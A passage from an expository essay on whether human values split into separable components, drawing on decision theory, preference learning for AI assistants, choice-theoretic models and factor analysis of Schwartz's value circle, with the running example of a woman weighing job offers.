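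An obvious reply is that s and t are artificial. Nobody wants less free time for its own sake, and t only looks like a value because, when s stays the same, each unit of free time given up comes with two extra units of pay. That seems right, but the reason comes from outside the mathematics of separability. It also doesn't decide between descriptions that are equally natural. Suppose Mara's utility is the logarithm of her salary minus twice the logarithm of her hours. Since salary is the hourly wage times hours, this equals the logarithm of her wage minus the logarithm of her hours. Salary and wage are both ordinary ways to think about pay, but they can rank two jobs differently, and hours count for twice as much in one description as in the other. (Rotating statistical factors creates a similar ambiguity.)

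### When values interact

An older objection to the additive form is that the value of a combination can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. The philosopher G. E. Moore called such combinations organic unities in 1903. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives three examples: mediocre footballers who play well together can beat a team of brilliant individualists, tasty ingredients can make a disgusting dish, and a knife is much more useful with a fork.

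Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, raised a related objection to a common method in moral philosophy. To show that some factor matters, philosophers describe two cases that differ only in that factor. If one case seems worse, they conclude that the factor makes a similar difference elsewhere. This conclusion follows if factors add up, but not if they interact. For instance, the difference between killing and letting die may matter in most situations but not in self-defence. Similarly, if Mara compares two jobs that differ only in salary, her answer may show only what salary is worth to her when combined with those hours and that work.

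One reply is that separability requires less than additivity. A fork makes a knife more valuable, but having the knife is never worse than not having it, so the ranking of "knife" and "no knife" stays the same. The disgusting dish is a more serious problem, because an ingredient that improves one recipe can ruin another. Mara's preferences might contain both kinds of interaction. Interesting work may be worth more to her when she isn't exhausted, which changes only the size of the benefit. But living near her parents could be a pleasure if she has free evenings and a source of guilt if she doesn't, which would reverse the ranking.

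Another reply is that some interactions disappear when value is measured on a different scale. In Smith and Dyer's health example, better health is worth more in a longer life, yet a sum of logarithms gives the same ranking. This is enough for predicting choices, but it doesn't answer someone who cares how much value each option has and not just how the options rank.

When the ranking does reverse, we can put the interacting attributes into one group. Bergstrom shows that a group is separable exactly when a single function can summarise its effect on the overall ranking. Mara's evenings and her distance from her parents could then form one component, family contact, with the interaction inside it. Smith and Dyer similarly mention redefining attributes as a remedy when difference independence fails. But each interaction handled this way reduces the number of components, and if every attribute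 interacted with every other, only one component would be left. Since we can always regroup, the claim that a person's values are separable after regrouping has little content unless something limits which groups we may use.

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public about which patients should receive a kidney. Ten of them applied thresholds or other non-linear transformations to a patient's features. This is some evidence against models that multiply each feature by a fixed weight, but it doesn't refute the additive form, which can apply a function of any shape to each feature.

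One participant's comment is better evidence of interaction. The participant was choosing between a patient who had a dependent and would live ten more years, and one who had none and would live twenty more, and said that ten years could be "the difference between leaving a child and leaving a young adult". The value of the extra years therefore depends on whether the patient has a child. But longer life is presumably better for both patients, so each attribute could still be separable.

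### Priorities about rules

Flanigan and Si's model starts from what a person wants a decision rule to achieve, rather than from attributes. A rule assigns an output to every possible case. In their running example, each case is a runaway trolley that threatens two groups of people, and the rule determines which group to spare. Someone might want the rule to save as many people as possible, to protect family members, and to avoid placing too much of the harm on any protected group. Each priority has its own utility function, which ranks all possible rules, and the priorities' weights add up to 1.

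Flanigan and Si use the weighted sum of the utilities only to measure how bad a learner's mistakes are. They avoid claiming that the person most prefers the rule with the highest total, since the person may have no settled way to trade off the priorities.

Researchers usually learn such preferences by asking a person about single cases, and the person has to work out what each priority implies for each case. In the model, the person imagines a complete rule, changes its output in that one case, and notes how much each priority's utility changes. The person repeats this for every possible rule, combines the results for each priority, for example by averaging, and then weighs the priorities against each other.

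The standard statistical model is much simpler. In a Bradley–Terry model, every output y in a case x has a score V(x, y), and the probability of choosing y over y′ is

1 / (1 + exp(−β[V(x, y) − V(x, y′)]))

This is the Boltzmann model of choice applied to two options. Flanigan and Si's model reduces to it under two restrictions. First, changing the output in one case must change each priority's utility by a fixed amount, whatever the rule does in other cases. Second, the person must always be able to choose, and any hesitation must appear only as random noise. The score is then the weighted sum of the priorities' contributions in that case, so we can't tell from the answers how many priorities there are.

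### What case-by-case questions miss

Many common ideas of fairness violate the first restriction, because they depend on the combination of decisions a rule makes. Flanigan and Si's smallest example has two goods and two recipients. If Mara's assistant assigns each of two free weekends to either her children or her parents, there are four possible rules. An egalitarian priority gives 1 to the two rules that split the weekends and 0 to the two that don't.

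The assistant asks her whether her children or her parents should get the first weekend. The egalitarian answer is whichever of them won't get the second. Both possibilities for the second weekend carry equal weight, so they cancel out and the egalitarian priority doesn't affect her answer. The same happens when the assistant asks about the second weekend.

Suppose Mara gives 90% of the weight to equality and 10% to a slight preference for her children. Only the slight preference affects her answers, so the assistant learns to give her children both weekends. By her own weights, that rule scores 0.10 and splitting the weekends scores 0.95. A better statistical method wouldn't help, because her answers are equally compatible with any weight on equality below 100%.

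A preference for proportional division can affect a person's answers and still mislead an assistant that learns from them. Suppose Mara wants her children to get 60% of the weekends, and a rule for dividing two weekends loses twice the square of its distance from that share. Splitting the weekends then scores −0.02, giving both to her children −0.32, and giving both to her parents −0.72. When the assistant asks about the first weekend, choosing her children gains 0.70 if the second goes to her parents and loses 0.30 if it goes to her children. Choosing her children scores higher on average, and the same is true for the second weekend, so Mara answers "children" both times. An assistant that treats the two answers as independent gives her children both weekends, although splitting them scores best by her own standard.

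Flanigan and Si's third example is equal treatment. When two patients differ only in ethnicity and each competes with the same third patient for a kidney, a rule is consistent if it chooses both of them over the third patient or neither. Consistency depends on both decisions, so questions about single cases can again miss this priority completely.

These proofs show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do. The complete cancellation comes from small, symmetrical examples. Flanigan and Si prove that with three or more recipients, what equality requires in one case depends on the others, but the two sides needn't balance exactly. The results also assume that people consider every possible rule equally when they answer. Mara would more likely have a particular pattern in mind, such as what her family did last month. If the assistant told her where the second weekend was going,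 her answer about the first would reveal that she cares about equality.

Priorities that depend on other cases can make someone prefer one option to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. A standard learner treats these inconsistent answers as noise, but they could be a sign that the questions left out something the person cares about.

### Forced answers and reported indecision

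The second restriction, that people can always choose, also fails in practice. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2021) builds several mathematical models of indecision from theories in philosophy, psychology and economics, and tests them on an online survey about allocating organs, in which some people could report indecision and others had to choose. In these models each option has an overall utility, and indecision depends on, for example, how close the two options' utilities are. Indecision alone is therefore not evidence that a person has several values.

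Flanigan and Si instead derive indecision from the priorities. They add up the weighted evidence for each option separately. If both totals are small, the person is indifferent, as with a trolley that will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If both are large and nearly equal, the person is in conflict, as when choosing between their mother and a thousand strangers.

In this model, conflict depends on how we divide a person's values. Suppose Mara's three components have equal weight and utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. Between A and B, family time and craft each favour A by 0.5, and income favours B by 1. After weighting, the evidence is one third on each side, or two thirds in total. If we merge income and craft into "career" by averaging them, craft's support for A cancels part of income's support for B, and the evidence falls to one sixth on each side. If indifference means a total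 below 0.4, Mara is in conflict with three components and indifferent with two. A report of conflict could distinguish these cases, but a forced choice can't, because the difference between the two sides is zero in both.

People hesitate when choosing between patients. Keswani and colleagues found that 6 of their 20 participants expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and that 4 changed their opinions during the interview. Flanigan and Si re-examined the transcripts, each of which covers three choices, and found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20. Eight participants showed these signs in at least two of their choices. The second count is higher partly because Flanigan and Si defined indecision broadly, including phrases such as "I think maybe" and mid-sentence corrections.

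To measure how much error forced answers cause, Flanigan and Si simulated people who chose among five candidates described by five features, with one priority for each feature. They drew 40 sets of weights at random, and a learning algorithm estimated the weights by selecting informative pairs to ask about. The algorithm assumed that people answer according to a Bradley–Terry model. It recovered the weights almost perfectly when the simulated people did so, but when they used some other method to settle conflict or indifference, the total error in the weights was between 14% and 24% of the maximum possible.

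The effect on decisions was much smaller on average than at worst. The losses below are shares of the difference in utility between the best and worst candidates:

| How the person settled undecided cases | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Following the weightiest priority that gave a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choosing the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

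Mara's assistant is accepting one job, so the worst case is more of a concern than the average. The average may matter more for a system that makes many small decisions.

Letting people report indecision made learning much faster. In a setting with moderate indecision, an algorithm that used these reports had a total weight error (maximum 2) of about 0.05 after 25 questions, and 0.014 after 100. An algorithm that received only forced answers, from people who followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions. Discarding the undecided answers gave an error of 0.34. It made almost no difference whether people distinguished conflict from indifference or simply said they were undecided. Forced answers did better only when indecision was extremely common.

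These gains may be smaller with real people, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately apart from some noise, whereas real people might say "undecided" to avoid thinking. The algorithm also chose its own questions, and undecided answers may be less informative when the questions are random. The algorithm started with all five priorities and only had to learn their weights, so the simulations don't show that reports of indecision can reveal how many priorities someone has.

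### Asking for priorities directly

Flanigan and Si propose asking people for their priorities. A learner would first ask the person to describe how a rule should and shouldn't behave. It would then ask about particular cases and the reasons for each answer, adding any new priorities that come up and reinterpreting earlier answers. Once the priorities have utility functions, each answer limits the possible weights. For example, if Mara says she is torn between two options, the weighted evidence for each must be large and nearly equal. Priorities that can't be detected from single cases would still need other kinds of questions, such as asking her to compare whole rules.

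This offers a way to choose between descriptions that fit equally well. Mara would never list x + 2y among the things she cares about, and she could say whether she thinks of pay as a salary or an hourly wage. She could also inspect the resulting list and correct it. Her priorities would then have a stronger claim to count in a decision made for her than components an analyst picked for convenience.

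It doesn't guarantee a single answer, though. Mara might say "my career" in one conversation and "money and doing good work" in another. Flanigan and Si note that people may not recall all their values, and they cite research suggesting that people often judge by quick intuition and supply reasons afterwards. They expect people to name their most important priorities first, so that a partial list would cover most of the weight. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

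Translating a priority into a utility function is also difficult. Flanigan and Si doubt that people have precise utilities over every possible rule. They suggest that the learner stay uncertain about the translation and ask further questions when the uncertainty would affect a decision. The same approach could apply to dividing a person's values into priorities. The assistant could work out which job it would choose if it treated "career" as one priority, and which if it treated income and craft as two, and ask Mara about the division only if the choices differed.

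## What choices reveal about the number of components

Mara can report her priorities only as accurately as she knows them, and economists have usually trusted choices more than statements. But without strong assumptions about how people decide, a person's choices are consistent with almost any number of components, even though some choices seem to reflect several considerations.

### Circular choices

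*Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) reports an experiment from the early 1950s in which 62 college students chose between three hypothetical marriage partners, x, y and z. From highest to lowest, the order was x, y, z for intelligence, y, z, x for beauty, and z, x, y for wealth. Mara's job offers have the same structure.

The students compared two partners at a time, on different occasions, and had to pick one. Seventeen of them (27%) picked x over y, y over z and z over x. May proposed that they chose whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria, a rule that produces this cycle.

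The direction of the cycles is better evidence for this than their number. All 17 of May's cycles ran in the direction that majority rule predicts. People who answered all three questions by tossing a coin would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but only half of those cycles would run in that direction. Other circular choices may be careless. When the sociologist Arnold Rose had 74 students compare crimes by seriousness, more than 90% of the cycles in the first session did not recur two months later.

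We can't infer the number of criteria from the cycles, though. The other 45 students heard the same three descriptions, and each student's choices fit a single ranking. Just two criteria can also explain the 17 circular patterns.

### How many rankings explain a person's choices

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, asked how many rankings it takes to explain everything a person chooses. A choice function gives the one option the person picks from each menu, or set of options on offer. A single ranking explains a choice function exactly when the function satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that whatever the person picks from a menu, she also picks from every smaller menu that contains it. When choices violate IIA, Kalai and colleagues allow several rankings, and each choice must be the best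 available option according to at least one of them.

With n options, n − 1 rankings are always enough to explain a person's choices. The construction starts with any option b that she doesn't pick from the full menu. Each of the other n − 1 options has a ranking that puts it first and b second. If she picks something other than b, the ranking that starts with her pick explains the choice. If she picks b, at least one option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking that starts with the missing option puts b above everything that remains.

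Suppose Mara compares offers two at a time by majority, which gives the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A, and takes A when all three are available. This violates IIA, because she turns A down when C is the only alternative. If b is B, the construction gives the rankings ABC and CBA. CBA explains her choice of C over A, and ABC explains the rest. If b is C, the construction gives ACB and BCA, which work equally well. As with her incomplete preference, two rankings are enough, but nothing determines which two.

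Two rankings are enough to explain any pattern of choices among three options, so finding two that fit reveals little about the person. There are 24 possible choice functions on three options (two possible answers for each of the three pairs, and three for the full menu). Six of them can each be explained by a single ranking, and the other 18 need two. The rankings ABC and CBA together explain 16, all except those in which she picks B from the full menu.

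As n grows, the share of choice functions that need all n − 1 rankings approaches 100%. With 20 options, Kalai and colleagues' formula implies that 18 or fewer rankings can explain less than 0.2% of the possible functions. This share gives every possible pattern equal weight, but real people choose less erratically. Explaining all of someone's choices among 20 options with three rankings would reveal a striking regularity, and Kalai and colleagues consider an explanation more meaningful the fewer rankings it needs. Finding the smallest number can be hard, however. In *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior*, Demuynck (2010) proved that testing whether K rankings are enough is NP-complete for any K of two or more.

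The smallest number of rankings that can explain a person's choices can also be higher or lower than the number of things the person cares about. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, a diner picks chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but picks steak when it also offers frog's legs. Explaining these choices takes two rankings, yet the diner may want only a good meal and see the frog's legs as a sign that the restaurant can cook steak. If someone always takes the second-largest slice of cake, explaining their choices takes three rankings for eight slices and seven for 100, though they may care about just two things, eating cake and not looking greedy. If a voter always picks the median candidate on a left–right scale, it takes more than 40 rankings for 100 candidates. A balance between two opposing considerations would explain the voter's choices better.

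The number of components inferred from choices can be too low. Suppose Mara takes the best-paid job if its pay is above a threshold, and otherwise takes the one with the most family time. She uses two considerations, but a single ranking explains all her choices. It places the jobs above the threshold first, in order of pay, and then the others in order of family time.

### When the aggregation rule is known

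Kalai and colleagues explain each choice by a single ranking, whereas Mara's considerations probably all influence each choice. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, studied models in which a rule combines the utility functions of a person's several "selves" into a choice. They proved that even a fully specified rule typically has no testable implications unless the number of selves is limited.

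Their proof relies on an index of irrationality, which counts violations of IIA. Roughly, a menu counts as a violation if the person rejects an option from it that they pick from some larger menu. The exact definition adds a condition on the menu's size. Mara's index is 1, because she takes A from the full menu and rejects it only when the alternative is C. The number of selves that guarantees an explanation rises in proportion to the index. In the working-paper version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), Ambrus and Rozen showed that "generically at most five 'reasons' are needed for every 'mistake'". The reasons are utility functions, and "generically" allows for exceptional cases. The bound assumes scale-invariance (roughly, that multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the choice).

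Five is an upper limit on how many selves an explanation needs, so it doesn't mean that five considerations lie behind Mara's one violation. The method of proof makes that reading even less plausible. Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer (2019) adapted the method to machine learning in *Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation*. They describe it as isolating the menus where violations occur and treating each group of them independently. In their version, six scoring functions can handle one such group, and 11 can handle two. These functions are tools for fitting exceptions, and we have no reason to expect a person to recognise them as values. Rosenfeld and colleagues wanted to predict which flights, hotels and news stories people choose, and for that purpose the number of functions only sets how flexible the model is.

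Ambrus and Rozen's result holds only "typically", and rules that ignore the menu are an exception. As Rosenfeld and colleagues point out, a weighted sum with fixed weights can never violate IIA. This prediction is testable, but it is the same for two components as for 20. Rules that respond to the menu can violate IIA, and with enough components they can produce any violations. At best, Mara's choices could show that such a rule needs some minimum number of components, but not that she has no more than that.

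### Models that choices can refute

Some models are restrictive enough that a person's choices can contradict them. *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) models a person who applies two criteria in a fixed order. The first eliminates any option that it ranks below another on the menu, and the second picks from those left. Either criterion may leave some pairs unranked, as long as the second settles the choice among the remaining options.

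This model can explain the same circular choices without a majority vote. Suppose B has a much shorter commute than C, and Mara considers the other differences in commute too small to matter. She first eliminates any job with a clearly worse commute than another on offer, then chooses by craft, on which she ranks the jobs C, A, B from best to worst. She picks A over B and C over A for craft, and B over C for the commute. When all three are available, she eliminates C because B has a much shorter commute, then picks A over B for craft. These choices match her earlier ones, but this explanation doesn't use family time or income.

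If Mara does use this method, her first criterion must rank B above C. She takes A from the full menu even though she prefers C to A, so something must eliminate C in the first round, and only B can do so. Her preference for C over A must belong to the second criterion, since otherwise C would eliminate A in the first round. Her preference for A over B could belong to either criterion.

The model can't explain someone who picks B over A and B over C but takes A when all three are available. If neither A nor C eliminates B on its own, they can't do so together. Manzini and Mariotti call the general condition Expansion, which says that if a person picks an option from each of two menus, she also picks it when the menus are merged. The other condition, Weak WARP, limits how much a preference between two options can reverse as menus grow. A choice function fits the two-stage method if and only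 if it satisfies both. For three options, the explanations compare as follows:

| Explanation | Choice functions it fits, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| One ranking | 6 |
| Two criteria in a fixed order | 12 |
| Two rankings, either of which can explain any choice | 24 |

Applying criteria in a fixed order therefore can't explain every choice function, even with an unlimited number of criteria. The 12 patterns that the two-stage method fits include all the cycles, which are common in experiments. Manzini and Mariotti cite an experiment in which 64% of the subjects made at least one circular set of choices among three options. But the method assumes two criteria, so a good fit doesn't rule out May's explanation with three.

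Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, get more from choices by using how often a person picks each option. In their model, a deliberate system controls the choice with probability α and always picks the best option in its ranking. Otherwise an automatic system chooses, with probabilities proportional to a weight w for each option. The probability of picking x from menu S is

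ρ(x, S) = (1 − α) · w(x) / Σ w(y) + α · [1 if x is the best option in S, otherwise 0]

where the sum covers every option y in S. If choices fit this model, exactly one combination of α, ranking and relative weights produces them, and menus of two and three options are enough to find it.

Suppose that on free evenings Mara calls her parents 40% of the time when the only alternative is television, and 40% of the time when it is the news. Between television and the news, she picks television 60% of the time. When all three are available, she calls her parents 31% of the time and does each of the others 34% of the time. Adding the news to the other two options therefore raises the odds of calling her parents rather than watching television from 0.67 to 0.92. The automatic system alone would keep those odds constant. They rise because the news takes a share of the automatic choices, while the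 deliberate system chooses to call her parents just as often as before. The only parameters that fit are α = 0.2, automatic weights in the ratio 1 : 3 : 3 for her parents, television and the news, and a deliberate ranking in the same order, which puts calling her parents first even though she does it least often.

The model also makes testable predictions. For example, it predicts that adding an option always lowers the probability of picking each of the others. But it needs precise frequencies from repeated choices, and Mara will accept only one of her three jobs. It also assumes that there are exactly two systems and that α is the same for every menu. Even unique parameters don't show what the two systems are. Masatlioglu and Vu note that the same formula describes someone with one set of preferences who sometimes fails to remember which option she liked best, so Mara's choices could fit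 the model even if her values had only one component.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle the number

When several explanations fit Mara's behaviour, choosing the simplest is not enough to identify her preferences, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which measures how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, meaning what the person does in every situation.

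Even an observer who knew the whole policy couldn't recover R, because every reward function is compatible with every policy. We only need a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the policy anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann then measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. Three absurd explanations of Mara's behaviour turn out to be among the simplest:

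- She values nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She values doing exactly what she does, and plans perfectly.
- She values doing anything except what she does, and her planner always picks the worst action.

Any explanation must contain enough information to generate Mara's policy, and these three contain almost nothing more. We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite, in which Mara hates everything she seems to value and her planner reliably aims for what she hates. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only a short extra instruction and leaves her behaviour unchanged.

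The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right explanation had the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones. They reason that a sensible explanation must specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and that people disagree about what counts as a bias, so these details can't simply be calculated from the policy. This argument is plausible, but even if it fails, simplicity gives no reason to prefer the sensible explanation to its opposite.

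The same construction applies to the number of components. We can attribute to Mara a list of reward functions of any length, along with a planner that either ignores the list or combines its entries to produce her policy, so her behaviour is compatible with three components, 30 or none. Preferring the shortest program would favour explanations with one reward function or none, because adding a separate component for craft would lengthen the program unless it shortened the rest of the description by more than its own length.

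The problem also applies to separating values from biases. When Mara picks C over A, she may value craft, or pride may be distorting her judgement about family time and income. Her behaviour is the same either way, but she has three components on the first reading and two on the second. Her own statements don't automatically settle which reading is right, because saying "craft matters to me" is also behaviour. It is evidence of a value only if we assume that people tend to know and say what they value.

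### Evidence and assumptions beyond choices

People do infer each other's values every day, and they often agree on what those values are. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions", beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which people could not have learned from observation alone. They see their result as a reason to make such assumptions explicit and as few as possible, rather than to give up on learning values.

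Looking inside the decision process could also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. Her call could come from either of two algorithms. If she wants to win money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she estimates her chance of winning from his behaviour and calls if it is below half.

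Examining Mara's brain in a similar way might show whether she evaluates family time, income and craft separately before comparing the jobs, which no list of her choices could show. However, we can tell the two Alices apart only because the variables in their programs have informative names. Brains have no such labels, so evidence from neuroscience also requires assumptions about what a signal represents.

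For an assistant, the more practical option is to assume something about Mara's own account of her values. Kalai and colleagues accept that an explanation should use such information when it is available. If we know that the cake-eater worries about looking greedy, we should include that worry when describing the options instead of searching for the fewest rankings. Ambrus and Rozen likewise conclude that researchers need reliable information about the number of selves from a source other than choices.

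The assistant could therefore assume that Mara's components are the considerations she names and still endorses on reflection. This assumption is open to challenge, but it makes it possible to check her account against her choices. If she names family time, income and craft, and says she decides between two jobs by majority, then choosing job B when job A is better on most of these would show that part of her account is wrong.

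## Components found by factor analysis

Psychologists often look for the components of human values by comparing the judgements of many people, rather than by studying one person's choices or statements. If people who care a lot about income also tend to care a lot about craft, the two may be aspects of one value. Statistical methods such as factor analysis can condense such patterns into a few dimensions. But many sets of dimensions can fit the same data equally well, and a dimension that describes how people differ may play no part in how any one of them decides.

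### From ratings to dimensions

The data form a table with a row for each person and a column for each item, such as the importance of a good income. An analyst first computes the covariance of each pair of items, which is positive if people who rate one item above its average also tend to rate the other above its average. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the weighted sum of the items that varies most across people. If Σ is the matrix of covariances, the weights w satisfy Σw = λw, where λ is the variance of the sum, and the first principal component is the solution with the largest λ. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Factor analysis, a close relative of PCA, explains each item by a few shared factors plus a remainder specific to that item.

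Suppose many people rate the importance of income and craft, each set of ratings has a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.6. The first principal component weights the two ratings equally and accounts for 80% of the total variance. The second is the difference between the two ratings and accounts for the other 20%. We might call the first "career" and the second "craft over money".

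But other pairs of factors reproduce the data just as well. In each row below, F1 and F2 are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, though they stand for different things in different rows:

| Reading of the factors | Income | Craft |
|---|---|---|
| Career, and craft over money | 0.89 F1 − 0.45 F2 | 0.89 F1 + 0.45 F2 |
| Mostly income, and mostly craft | 0.95 F1 + 0.32 F2 | 0.32 F1 + 0.95 F2 |
| Income, and craft apart from income | F1 | 0.6 F1 + 0.8 F2 |

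For any row, if we multiply the two items' numbers for F1, do the same for F2, and add the results, we get 0.6, apart from rounding. The rows differ only in how far we have rotated the axes, so no amount of data on these two items could favour one row over another. Additive utility functions allow a similar choice of coordinates.

Even the number of factors is undetermined here. A single shared factor with a weight of 0.77 on each item, plus a separate remainder for each item, also gives a correlation of 0.6. Data on more items can rule out some numbers of factors, but an analyst can still rotate the factors if two or more are shared.

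PCA gives the first row because it requires the first principal component to capture as much variance as possible. This requirement is a convention, and its result depends on the rating scale. If the income ratings were twice as spread out, the first principal component would weight income almost three times as heavily as craft. An analyst who wanted each factor to match one item closely would choose the second row instead.

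### Schwartz's circle of values

In 1992, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz produced one of the most widely used lists of human values. It has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. For example, defying authority can serve self-direction and stimulation, but it conflicts with conformity.

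Schwartz, unlike most researchers, did not treat the ten values as separate things. He wrote in 1992 that "our theory-based partitioning of the space is arbitrary". Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, returned to this idea and divided the same circle into 19 values. They surveyed 6,059 people in ten countries, with three questions for each value, and the answers supported distinguishing all 19. They still let researchers choose whether to use the 19 values, the original ten, four broader groups or two.

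One reason for dividing values more finely was to improve prediction. Schwartz's original definition of security covered both personal safety and the stability of society. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for a stable society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, but concern for personal safety didn't predict it. Someone studying attitudes to immigration therefore has a good reason to separate the two.

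The data do limit the choice of components somewhat. Schwartz and colleagues considered splitting stimulation into excitement, novelty and challenge, but kept it as one value because answers to the items for all three were so closely related. They also added humility, because several items meant to measure tradition formed a separate group.

The boundaries between values affect how an assistant would divide Mara's. Among the ten values, her concern for income fits best under power, which includes control over resources, and craft fits under achievement, which includes demonstrating competence. Power and achievement both belong to a broader group called self-enhancement, so using the four groups would merge income and craft into something like "career". But the 2012 version drops competence from achievement. Craft then fits better under self-direction of thought, which includes the freedom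 to cultivate one's abilities and belongs to a different group, openness to change. An assistant using the 2012 definitions would keep income and craft apart even with only four groups.

A circle also makes the rotation problem worse. If values were spaced evenly around a perfect circle, ratings would vary equally in every direction across it, so even PCA's convention wouldn't pick out an axis. Schwartz has advised against using exploratory factor analysis to look for factors in these data. Researchers usually draw the circle with multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that highly correlated items are close together.

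The largest component in people's ratings of values may mostly measure how highly they rate everything, rather than a particular value. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, analysed six samples, including 54,673 adults in 29 European countries. In every sample, people's scores on the first principal component correlated at least 0.978 with their average rating of all ten values.

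Schwartz attributes differences in people's average ratings to how they habitually use the rating scale. Borg and Bardi think these differences may partly reflect how strongly values guide a person's life, since people with higher average ratings also reported a somewhat stronger sense of direction (a correlation of 0.22). That evidence is weak, because a habit of giving high ratings would raise both scores. On either view, rating everything higher wouldn't help Mara choose between jobs.

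### Why a population factor may be absent from every individual

A survey taken once measures differences between people. To study structure within one person, researchers have to measure that person repeatedly, or at least examine how the person's own ratings relate to each other. Measurements are called ergodic if their correlations are the same between people as within each person. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* gives the example of height and weight. Taller people tend to be heavier, and a child gets heavier while growing taller.

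Two variables can also have a correlation across people that is the opposite of their correlation within each person. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, describe a hypothetical population in which coffee makes everyone more neurotic, but less neurotic people drink more of it because they worry less about their health. In this population, coffee drinking and neuroticism correlate negatively across people but positively within each person.

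The same could happen with income and craft. Some people care about work more than others, so the two ratings may rise together across the population and produce a "career" factor. Mara's overall interest in work might be stable, while her attention shifts from income to craft once she has paid the bills. Her repeated ratings would then produce a factor that contrasts the two, not a career factor. If everyone were like her, the career factor would accurately describe how people differ from each other, but not how any one person's concerns vary over time.

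Kievit and colleagues cite simulations in which every person varied along two, three or four dimensions over time, yet a one-factor model could fit a single survey of the whole population.

For example, in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) had 101 young adults each do nine cognitive tasks on about 100 days. People who score well on one cognitive task usually score well on others, which psychologists attribute to a general factor, g. This factor was much less prominent in the day-to-day variation within individuals, and the factor structure also differed from person to person. Some causes of variation operate at only one level. Genes, for instance, differ between people but not within one person from day to day.

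Factor analysis can also miss a value entirely. If everyone gave their children's safety the highest rating, the item would have no variance and couldn't contribute to any factor. Measuring one person repeatedly doesn't solve this, because a concern that Mara always rates equally highly would be missing from her own factors too. Some of the things that matter most to people may hardly vary, so both methods could miss them.

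### Does the circle hold within individuals?

Schwartz's explanation of the circle is about individuals, because a single person feels the conflict between values such as power and universalism. In *Examining the consistency and coherence of values in young children*, Collins, Lee and colleagues (2017) credit the first tests of this idea in adults to one team of Borg, Bardi and Schwartz and another of Gollan and Witte.

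Borg, Bardi and Schwartz used five samples: 327 psychology students and 69 other students in Britain, 2,261 people representative of the British population, 151 American adults, and 75 students in Iran. They subtracted each person's average rating from each of that person's ratings, so that only relative importance counted. They then fitted an unfolding model, which places people and values on the same map, with each person closer to the values they consider more important. The values formed a circle in all five samples, largely in the predicted order, and the model represented most people well. Nobody can be close to two values on opposite sides of the circle, so the good fit suggests that few people give top priority to both.

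This goes beyond correlations across people, but the model fits one map to everyone's ratings together rather than deriving a separate circle for each person. The method can also produce circles too easily. Borg and Bardi explain that an analyst has to subtract the ratings from some constant to turn them into distances. If the constant is very large, any ratings fit perfectly, with the values in a circle and the people bunched at its centre.

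Borg and Bardi reanalysed the samples using the original ratings and the smallest suitable constant. The circle appeared again, as a nearly flat disc in a three-dimensional map. The third dimension mostly reflected people's average ratings. This makes it less likely that the circle came only from how they had adjusted the data.

Gollan and Witte tested whether each person's value profile fits the theory. A profile that fits should peak at one value, fall gradually on both sides and reach its lowest point at the opposite value. They compared each profile with ten ideal curves, one peaking at each value, and kept the highest correlation. Collins and colleagues report that this correlation averaged 0.61 for adults. Random profiles average 0.49 because the method keeps the best of ten correlations, so the evidence from individuals is positive but fairly weak.

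Repeated measurement supports the circle too. *Testing the Circular Structure and Importance Hierarchy of Value States* covers 13,873 actions by 374 people, who reported their values during daily life. The values behind these actions formed the expected circle only when the actions were voluntary. Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, compared the structure of general value preferences with that of values reported in everyday actions, both between and within persons. All four structures matched Schwartz's model to some degree.

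The structure found across people therefore seems to be a better guide to individuals for values than for cognitive ability. An assistant that learned Mara cares a lot about benevolence could reasonably guess that she cares less about power. But even if Mara's own values formed a circle, it would still be a continuum, so it wouldn't tell the assistant how many components to count.

### Principal components of preference data

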